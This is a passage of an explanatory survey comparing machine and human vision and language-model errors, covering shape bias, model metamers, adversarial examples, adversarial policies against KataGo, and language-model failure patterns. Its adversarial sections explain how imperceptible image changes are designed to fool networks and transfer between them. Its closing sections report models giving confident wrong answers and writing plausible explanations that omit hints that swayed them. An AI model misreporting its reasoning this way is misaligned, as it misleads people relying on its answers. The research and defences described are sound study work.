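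Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the shape bias score. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at textures, even if it is no better at shapes. The images are also a problem. When 88 people tried to name the shape or the texture, they agreed fairly well on the shapes (a multi-rater kappa of 0.73) but poorly on the textures (0.29). Some people in the original experiment may have chosen the shape because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

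Kim and colleagues built a replacement from clearer pictures. People's agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. On average, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified 46% of its shapes and 63% of its textures. These two percentages come from different objects, so the gap is only weak evidence that the networks still rely more on texture than on shape.

### Where newer models stand

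Standard training still produces networks that favour texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this on a smaller version of the cue-conflict test, and also that adding language to the training shifted networks towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that networks trained to generate images also lean towards shape much more than conventional classifiers do.

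Vision-language models fall between standard networks and people in shape bias. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested them on the original cue-conflict images in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* and measured shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when the models chose from a list of labels. Rewording the prompt moved the score only between 49% and 72%. The models tested, which included GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0, are several generations old. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) reused the same scores in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, so that paper doesn't show how later models would do.

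Lu and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on IllusionBench, a set of pictures in which a scene, such as a village or a bank of clouds, forms the outline of something else, such as a cat or a teapot. GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15.2% of pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%. These low scores may be partly due to the instructions. The paper's main text describes a prompt to look for the shape, but the prompt printed in its methods is only to pick the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that named the scene would have followed that prompt correctly.

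The 2026 study by Gavrikov and colleagues tests newer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on seven conflicts other than texture against shape. In one, the coarse detail of a picture shows one object and the fine detail shows another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, while the four models with detailed results did so between 42.1% and 60.4% of the time. But people were less consistent than Google's Gemma-4-12B when the researchers printed the name of one object across a picture of another. People chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, and the model chose it 93.4% of the time.

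Many of these preferences were specific to particular models. With two objects side by side, Gemma-4-12B named the left one in 72.2% of cases, while people were almost evenly split. With one object above the other, Gemma-4-12B named the top one more often, while InternVL3.5-8B named the bottom one more often. Models from the same family could differ just as much. Across sizes of Qwen3.5, the share of answers that matched the pictured object rather than the printed word ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%.

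A prompt can correct some of this. Asking for the printed word made all four models give it more than 98% of the time, but asking for the coarse object raised its share to at most 67.5%. Gavrikov and colleagues looked for the cause in the numbers that the vision encoder produces from the picture and passes to the language model. Several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from those numbers, so little information about them reached the language model for a prompt to draw on.

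### Images that only one network recognises

Networks also treat some pictures as equivalent even though they look completely different to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to produce such pictures on purpose. In the study of colour vision, metamers are mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces almost the same numbers inside a network.

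To make one, the researchers ran a network on a photograph, say of a bear, and recorded the numbers at a chosen layer. They then ran the network on random noise and measured the difference between the two sets of numbers at that layer. A program adjusted the noise's pixels step by step to shrink the difference, leaving the network's weights fixed. The later layers use only the matched numbers, so the network also labels the finished image "bear". The team kept an image only if its numbers matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of pictures matched each other, and the network gave the image and the photograph the same label.

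People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise those from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. For late layers, their accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6%) for all ten standard networks tested. Many of these images looked like coloured noise. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result, with metamers that sounded like noise.

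Texture bias doesn't explain why people struggle to recognise these metamers. Metamers from networks trained on ImageNet pictures repainted to reduce texture bias were just as hard to recognise. Adversarial training, which adds images altered to mislead the network, made the metamers easier to recognise but still much harder than photographs.

Most other networks couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50 either. Across 219 layers from many image networks, people largely recognised the same metamers as other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own "idiosyncratic invariances", meaning changes to an image that make no difference to that network but matter to people and to other networks.

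Networks nevertheless agree strongly on cue-conflict images, probably because those images still contain shapes and textures like the ones in the networks' shared training photographs. The photographs include nothing like coloured noise, so training on them does little to determine how a network responds to it. For the same reason, metamers are a poor guide to how often networks fail on ordinary pictures.

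People might have idiosyncratic invariances too, but nobody can check, because making a metamer requires access to all the numbers inside the system. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and some design changes made networks' invariances less idiosyncratic, so a recognition system doesn't need so many idiosyncratic ones.

### What a decade of progress removed

Most of the networks in these experiments only name objects. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (July 2026) examined how nine vision-language models from 2017 to 2025 describe whole scenes. Four were early captioning systems, and five were general models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Half of the 200 pictures were everyday scenes from a standard collection, and half were film frames showing complicated social behaviour. For each picture, 20 people each wrote a description,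 and another group voted for the best one, which became the standard.

For the film frames, the early systems wrote worse descriptions than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while the five newer models came close to the highest-ranked human ones. The newer models might have seen the films in training, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 pictures that had never been online. The newer models again came close to people.

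The researchers sorted the failures into five types:

| Type | What happens | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model misses a relevant object | Almost none |
| Recognition | It gives an object the wrong name | Almost none |
| Hallucination | It describes an object that isn't there | Almost none |
| Scene understanding | It recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | Few |
| Spatial dependence | Its description depends on other parts of the picture than people's do | Still common enough to matter |

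One early system described a frisbee that wasn't in the picture. Newer models still made occasional mistakes. Gemini, for example, mistook a wall lamp for a second gun.

To measure spatial dependence, the researchers covered about a third of each picture at a time, in three positions, and checked how much each cover changed the description. They counted an error when a model's pattern of changes matched people's much less closely than people's patterns matched each other. This measure is rough because it uses only three positions per picture, and a spatial dependence error doesn't show that the description was wrong. Descriptions without any identified error averaged 0.71 for similarity to the standard, compared with 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error and 0.38 for those with a hallucination.

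The other errors nearly disappeared in one-sentence descriptions of 200 pictures. This doesn't contradict the HumanVQA results, where recent models still missed different questions than people did. Those questions often depended on small details that a one-sentence description can leave out. Murlidaran and Eckstein themselves cite work in which models of this kind had trouble with counting, orientation and spatial relations.

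### Training networks to see more like people

Since training shapes what a network relies on, researchers have tried to make training more like human learning. Lu and colleagues imitated the development of eyesight. A newborn sees a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, while a standard network trains on sharp photographs from the start. The researchers processed the training pictures to match human vision as it develops from birth to age 25, then tested the networks on sharp pictures.

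A ResNet-50 with standard training had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the developmental training raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 90%, which is within the human range, but with lower accuracy. Contrast had the largest effect, and imitating only its development gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. Showing the same stages in random order had a weaker effect.

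The networks also improved on tests other than cue conflict. On IllusionBench, the most shape-biased version named 36.2% of the hidden shapes, up from 8.7% for the standard network. A network trained on repainted pictures named only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. A high score on the cue-conflict test therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise an overall shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network trained on data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness, moved close to people on the cue-conflict test. The paper describes this as a shift in preference and doesn't claim that the network depends less on texture.

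In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) changed which objects a network treats as similar. One widely used network had similar internal numbers for lizards and some plants and fruits because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

The researchers began with 4.7 million human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least. A network can do the same task. If S is its measure of how similar two pictures are, the probability that it pairs pictures a and b and leaves out c is

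exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)).

If a network gives a lizard and a leaf a similarity score of 2, the lizard and a dog 1, and the dog and the leaf 0, it has about a 67% probability of choosing the dog as the odd one out. Most people would choose the leaf.

There were too few human answers to retrain large networks directly, so the team first adjusted one network, the teacher, to reproduce people's choices and uncertainty. The team then used the teacher to produce choice probabilities for 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks to match those probabilities.

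The original networks agreed with the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time on sets of three from broadly different categories, where guessing would give 33%. After the training they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more than the 62% agreement among people. This is possible because the majority choice is easier to match than one person's. Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly beat the better original networks, but did worse than the retrained ones.

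Accuracy rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A too, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. The networks also did better when tested on different subtypes of a category from those they were trained on. When they learned new categories from a single example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

With these gains, the networks make fewer of the errors that people would avoid. Similarity judgements and accuracy can't show whether the remaining errors fall on the same pictures that people miss. Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that a perfect match with people is always desirable, since human judgements contain mistakes and contradictions that a network would copy.

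## Why can a change too small to notice alter a network's answer?

A network can classify a photograph correctly and then misclassify a copy that a person can't distinguish from the original. Researchers call the copy an adversarial example if someone altered it on purpose to cause the error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that recognises a panda but gives a different answer for a copy with tiny changes.

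Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and every picture they tried, they found a nearly indistinguishable copy that the network misclassified. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", whatever they showed.

Random changes do much less harm than changes of the same size designed to fool the network. When the researchers designed such changes to handwritten digits, a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. The harm therefore depends less on the size of a change than on how well it fits the network's weights.

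### How small shifts add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes can alter a network's answer because networks are too linear. In a linear classifier, each input affects the score in proportion to its weight, and the effects add up. Early explanations were nearly the opposite, attributing the errors to the complexity of deep networks, whose output might jump unpredictably from one input to the next.

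Take a linear classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that every weight has a size of 0.01, but some are positive and some negative. Now shift each input by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Shift it up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative. Every shift then raises the score, and the total is

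150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the direction of each shift is random instead, most of the effects cancel out. What typically remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The matched shifts move the score almost 400 times as far as the random ones, although both change every input by the same tiny amount. Suppose the classifier chooses between "panda" and "gibbon", the score is the logarithm of the odds of "gibbon", and "panda" starts with a probability of 95%. The matched shifts reduce that probability to about 5%, while the random ones leave it at about 95%. The effect depends on having many inputs. With the same weights and only 784 inputs, as in a small picture of a digit, the matched shifts would move the score by only 0.03.

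Deep networks aren't linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. To test this explanation, they calculated changes as if a network were linear and applied them to real networks. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were visible, shifting pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits easily. Training on digits with random noise gave almost no protection, which is consistent with the linear explanation.

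Many deep networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces, each covering a small region of possible inputs. The linear account assumes that a photograph and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay on different pieces in the networks tested, and that the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The sum above therefore doesn't describe a deep network exactly, but small shifts could still add up across many pieces as long as the weights don't change too much from one piece to the next.

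### Fragile but useful features

The arithmetic explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that make this possible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks respond to faint patterns because those patterns predict the label.

They define a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

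average of y × f(x) > 0.

A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even after somebody makes the most damaging small change allowed to every image. Otherwise it is fragile ("non-robust" in the paper). Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally. Unlike a shortcut such as the grass behind a cow, a fragile feature keeps predicting the label in new photographs and fails only when somebody tampers with it.

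To show that such features exist, the team used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an already trained network put it in a different class, then relabelled it as that class. Each class always moved to the same new class. If cats moved to "deer", the new collection contained pictures labelled "deer" that any person would call cats. The team trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs.

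A network that had learned only what people can see would call ordinary cats "deer" and get nearly everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the faint alterations, because only those alterations linked the label "cat" to anything found in real cats. Another version of the experiment used random new labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with similar results. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs.

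| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Part of ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class moved to a fixed new class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The higher figures for random labels are weaker evidence than they look. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also slightly strengthened ordinary, robust features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly labelled pictures, so some of the success with random labels did not come from fragile features. After training on the pictures with fixed new classes, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features do not explain the 43.7% result.

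Another objection is that a feature can help with labelling without containing much information about the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on collections of pictures with mainly robust or mainly fragile features, using methods that don't need labels. In one such method, a network learns to match different versions of the same picture. On CIFAR-10, the robust collection gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures gave, and the fragile collection gave 43% of it. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are closer to shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits how "real" the features are, but it doesn't contradict the original result, which concerned networks trained with labels.

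Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation is widely accepted, and they propose superposition as another. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which causes those features to interfere with each other. The interference is slight in ordinary pictures, where few features are active, but an alteration can activate many features a little, and their combined interference can produce a strong false signal for another feature. This explanation combines the linear account's idea that small effects add up with the idea that networks respond to real features.

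The researchers' clearest evidence comes from very small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units, so features had to share units. Networks with more sharing were generally easier to mislead, and training them to resist altered inputs reduced the sharing. For a full-sized image network, the researchers could measure sharing only indirectly and could not change it directly. They found that more resistant networks seemed to share less, but they could not show that sharing made networks easier to mislead.

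### Why one altered picture can mislead several networks

Adversarial examples often mislead networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to mislead one small network and gave them to another of a different size, which got 20.3% of them wrong. When they altered digits to mislead the second network, the first got 6.6% wrong. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some adversarial examples also misled networks trained on entirely different pictures.

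On the linear account, a change that misleads one network tends to mislead another because networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple linear classifier digits made to mislead a deep network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Even twelve networks voting together misclassified 87.9% of digits altered to mislead only one of them.

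Ilyas and colleagues have a similar explanation, but in theirs, networks share fragile features. They used a ResNet-50 to make the pictures with fixed new classes, then trained networks of five designs on them. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled most often, as one would expect if both results depend on the same features.

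However, some adversarial examples rarely fool other networks. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made altered pictures that misled one network 98.6% of the time but led a newly trained network to the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial examples. His pictures also contained almost no useful features for another network to learn. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% when he used standard examples.

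Nakkiran also showed that a network can be easy to mislead even when the data contain no fragile features. He mislabelled 10% of a set of all-black and all-white pictures with a little noise, then trained a network to tell the two kinds apart. A sensible classifier for this task could withstand very large changes. But once the network had memorised the wrong labels, shifting each pixel by a hundredth changed its answer for almost every test picture. Stopping the training before the network memorised the wrong labels prevented the problem.

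In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the team behind the relabelling experiment replied that it had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. It argued that fixing the flaws of individual networks won't remove the weakness as long as networks also rely on fragile features.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They altered CIFAR-10 photographs to mislead one network, then tested the alterations on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. When no colour value could change by more than 1/255, 64% of the successful alterations had little effect on the other four, meaning less than a tenth of the difference between ordinary photographs of the two classes. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect.

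The smallest changes that fool a network often exploit quirks of that network alone, while somewhat larger ones mostly exploit features that many networks use and people don't. Changes of the first kind are also easier to undo. When the researchers slightly rotated, cropped, mirrored or recoloured the altered pictures, about 95% of standard adversarial examples kept their false label, but about 86% of those made not to fool other networks went back to the right one.

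### Are people immune?

Researchers had mostly assumed that adversarial examples do not affect people. Zhou and Firestone tested this assumption in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), using a series of experiments with about 200 people or more in each. Some of the images were patterns like the "crossword puzzle" in Firestone's argument about fair comparisons.

In one experiment, people saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They correctly identified the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the alternative was instead the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had labelled "bagel", people favoured the first choice for 71% of the patterns, down from 94% with random labels.

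People could also guess the network's wrong answer for many altered digits, but those changes were easy to see and sometimes covered 14% of the picture. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in Goodfellow and colleagues' well-known altered panda. They suggested that this may reflect the limits of eyes and screens more than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects, since some alterations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor.

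*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes how much the agreement between people and networks means. It attributes much of that agreement to people making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, with only a few labels to choose from. For example, a round orange blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, even to someone who sees neither in it. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance.

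Neither study settles whether people respond to changes they would hardly notice. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) by showing people two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For instance, one version of an omelette photo was altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other to make them answer "truck". People had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Because the pictures stayed the same while the question changed, a general preference for the sharper or less distorted version couldn't explain the results.

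When the changes were at most 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale, people chose the networks' preferred version 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was tiny, but with 389 participants it was unlikely to be chance. It grew with larger changes, and people chose the preferred version about 56% of the time on average across the four sizes tested, from 2 to 16 steps. People also responded more to changes made with vision transformers than with convolutional networks, perhaps because the transformers' changes followed object edges more closely.

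These results show that the alterations can influence people, but not that people make the same mistakes as the networks. Participants who had to classify a single altered picture made few errors, even at 16 steps. The alteration slightly influenced people's choices when they had to pick between two nearly identical pictures, but it changed how the networks classified the picture itself.

### How far training helps

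The usual defence is adversarial training, with the altered pictures correctly labelled. Crawford and colleagues' 2026 results show what it achieves for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to any colour value | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The improvement is large, but the network still misclassifies more than a third of pictures at 8/255, a change that leaves the objects easy for people to recognise. It also makes about twice as many errors on ordinary pictures as the normally trained network. If fragile features are useful, we should expect some extra errors, because a network that stops using them loses information. This experiment was designed to compare kinds of adversarial example, so its 61.6% accuracy is not the highest achieved.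 The figure also comes from one method of altering small pictures in ten classes, and other methods may cause more errors.

Filtering the training pictures offers less protection. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-10 with mainly robust features and found that normal training on it produced a fairly resistant network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network got 42.2% right with changes of size 3/255 but only 2.0% with changes of size 8/255. Fragile features had reappeared, apparently because a network can build them even from pictures selected for robust ones.

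The board game Go provides a test outside image recognition. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a computer opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent learned to make KataGo mishandle large groups of stones that form a ring, a strategy that wouldn't fool a human amateur. One of the researchers, an experienced player, learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The opponent could beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps per move, so more calculation didn't reliably fix the weakness.

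In these Go games, every stone is visible and the moves are legal but unusual, so the failures don't depend on changes too small to notice. As with adversarial pictures, a system with excellent average performance fails badly on inputs that somebody has searched for.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such games to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The developer added more positions in February 2024, including some from that opponent. The researchers then trained another opponent, which built larger, more oblong rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps per move. These win rates were lower than those against KataGo before the extra training, so the training made the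 strategy harder to use but did not eliminate it.

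## Which mistakes do language models make that people do not?

It took a specially trained opponent to expose KataGo's weakness, but people who use chatbots come across strange mistakes without looking for them. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay by Schneier and Sanders, argues that these mistakes, unlike human ones, don't cluster by topic. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, but a language model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The essay also argues that models show no signs of ignorance when they make mistakes. A person who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know", while a model can sound equally confident whether it is right or absurdly wrong. The essay's third claim is that small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different answers,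 though it presents this as a weakness that people share.

The essay is nearly two years old, which is a long time for language models. Later studies count against at least the strong form of the claim about clustering. They give more support to the claim about ignorance, and they suggest that irrelevant wording affects the best current models much less than it affected older ones.

### Where the odd errors come from

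Miscounting the letters in a word is a well-known example. A language model receives tokens, not letters. Suppose the software cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model gets three identification numbers, say 496, 675 and 15717, which contain no information about spelling. To count the r's in one step, it must have learned from other text that these tokens contain one, zero and two r's, and it must add those numbers. A person can see the ten letters and count the r's directly. The task becomes much easier if the model first writes the word letter by letter, because each letter then usually gets its own token.

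Besides tokenization, how common an answer is in ordinary text can affect a language model's accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe a test in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a string. GPT-4 answered 30 both when the correct answer was 30 and when it was 29. They attribute this to "30" being much more common than "29" in ordinary text. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of Internet text, so its answers tend towards common strings, even in tasks where it shouldn't matter how common the answer is.

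A rough calculation shows how a model could answer 30 even when the string it is counting points to 29. Suppose the information the model has extracted from the string favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but 30 appears five times as often as 29 in similar text. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 3 in favour of 30. Taking frequency into account is sensible when predicting the next word of a web page, but it can produce the wrong count.

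McCoy and colleagues found the same tendency in other simple tasks:

| Task for GPT-4 | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely string of words | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |

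A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12. A person who can shift letters by 13 places can also shift them by 12, and a slip would usually produce a misspelled word, not a different sentence.

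A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported tests of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. The model was almost as good at rare versions of most tasks as at common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, though the second-letter version took far more tokens. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. When the team made a sorting task harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that involve no probabilistic judgement, such as one that runs a short program.

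Models have improved a lot since then. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) notes that leading models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has now proved open theorems. But results still depend heavily on whether a model can reason before answering. On 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, GPT-5.1 got 8.8% right when it answered almost immediately and 93.2% when it reasoned at length. Most people would also do badly without scratch paper, so a test that makes a model answer at once can exaggerate how much its errors differ from human ones.

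Next-token training can also make a fact available in only one direction. The sentence "The lighthouse keeper's daughter is Ada Voss" trains a model to predict "Ada Voss" from the words before it, but doesn't directly train it to predict "the lighthouse keeper" after a question about Ada Voss's father. The model may therefore be able to say who the lighthouse keeper's daughter is but not who Ada Voss's father is, unless its training text also states the fact the other way round. Researchers call this the reversal curse. It affects facts a model has to recall from its weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can usually answer both questions.

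Some failures seem to come from a detail that suggests the wrong answer. Suppose a user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash just down the road. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias and tests 12 recent models on similar traps, in which the obvious answer overlooks a missing prerequisite, a rule or the surroundings. Awkward phrasing doesn't seem to explain the failures, because how natural a question sounded barely correlated with how hard it was (−0.06).

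The order in which a model writes its reply may contribute to the error. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the car wash problem, points out that a model produces its reply from left to right. If the instructions require the conclusion first, the model commits to "walk" before writing any of the reasoning that might have led to "drive". The explanation that follows may then justify the wrong answer. The paper cites earlier research in which hints in the prompt pushed models towards wrong answers, and the models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the hints.

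### Do errors follow difficulty?

If a model's errors were spread evenly across all questions, knowing how hard a question is for people wouldn't help predict whether the model will get it wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers rated each question from 0 to 100 by the share of ordinary people expected to fail it.

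Models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, in almost every combination of model and task. This contradicts the idea that a model is as likely to fail an easy question as a hard one. However, Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which people could rely on a model to answer correctly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it still failed some very easy ones. They point out that someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will not expect it to fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

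For newer models, the Korean exam measures difficulty better, because hundreds of thousands of people took it and the error rate for each question is public. Park and colleagues found that these error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' accuracy from question to question when the models answered at once, but only 18% when they reasoned. Difficulty for people therefore predicts models' accuracy only weakly, especially when the models reason. Part of the decline may be because reasoning leaves few errors to predict. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right with reasoning, which is about two errors.

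Reasoning also introduced a few errors on easier questions. On 11 of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of exam takers got wrong, one Qwen3 model was usually right when it answered immediately, but its reasoning version was usually wrong. In some such cases, the models abandoned the textbook method for a more advanced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar scores, but reasoning mainly removed worse-than-human results on the hardest questions for Sonnet 4.5 and on easier questions for Sonnet 4.

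Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found a similar divergence with problems from an American school mathematics competition. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a network's chance of success from the numbers inside it just before it starts its answer. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the predicted difficulty and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the highest. The probe also predicted the model's failures better than student difficulty did.

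A strong model can also solve many problems that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 72.5% on the 43 puzzles where all three human judgements were wrong. The researchers inspected these puzzles and found no single cause.

How closely a model's mistakes match people's also depends on how the model was trained. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) gave people and small models deliberately confusing computer code. The accuracy of four reasoning models correlated with human accuracy at between 0.30 and 0.47. Models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions showed almost no correlation, so even an experienced programmer would have trouble guessing where they would fail.

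*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models poorly estimated how hard students would find questions, even when told to imagine being a weak student. Larger models agreed more with each other, but their estimates were not reliably closer to how hard students found the questions.

### Do models show when they don't know?

Zhou and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant includes "I don't know" and text that doesn't answer the question. The earliest models were often avoidant, mostly because they produced irrelevant text. Further training to follow instructions and please human raters made models correct more often, but it also replaced many avoidant answers with plausible wrong ones. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models were also rarely much more avoidant on hard questions than on easy ones, whereas a person who knew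 their own limits would be.

When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check models' answers, the participants often accepted wrong ones, including answers to questions they considered hard. They caught errors more reliably in easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check. The models were probably overconfident partly because developers had penalised hedging in training. The study doesn't cover reasoning models, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

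More recent research suggests that signs of an error often exist inside the network, even if the reply doesn't show them. Given one problem that GPT-OSS-20B would solve and one that it would fail, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe scored the first higher 78% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting, where guessing would give 50%. At the highest setting, this fell to 64%, although the model became more accurate. A more complex probe reached 76% at that setting.

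Other errors are harder to detect from a model's uncertainty. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared models with a stronger one, token by token. When a model made something up, its uncertainty rose and then returned to normal within one token, but it stayed more likely to make up something else for up to 23 times longer. The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.

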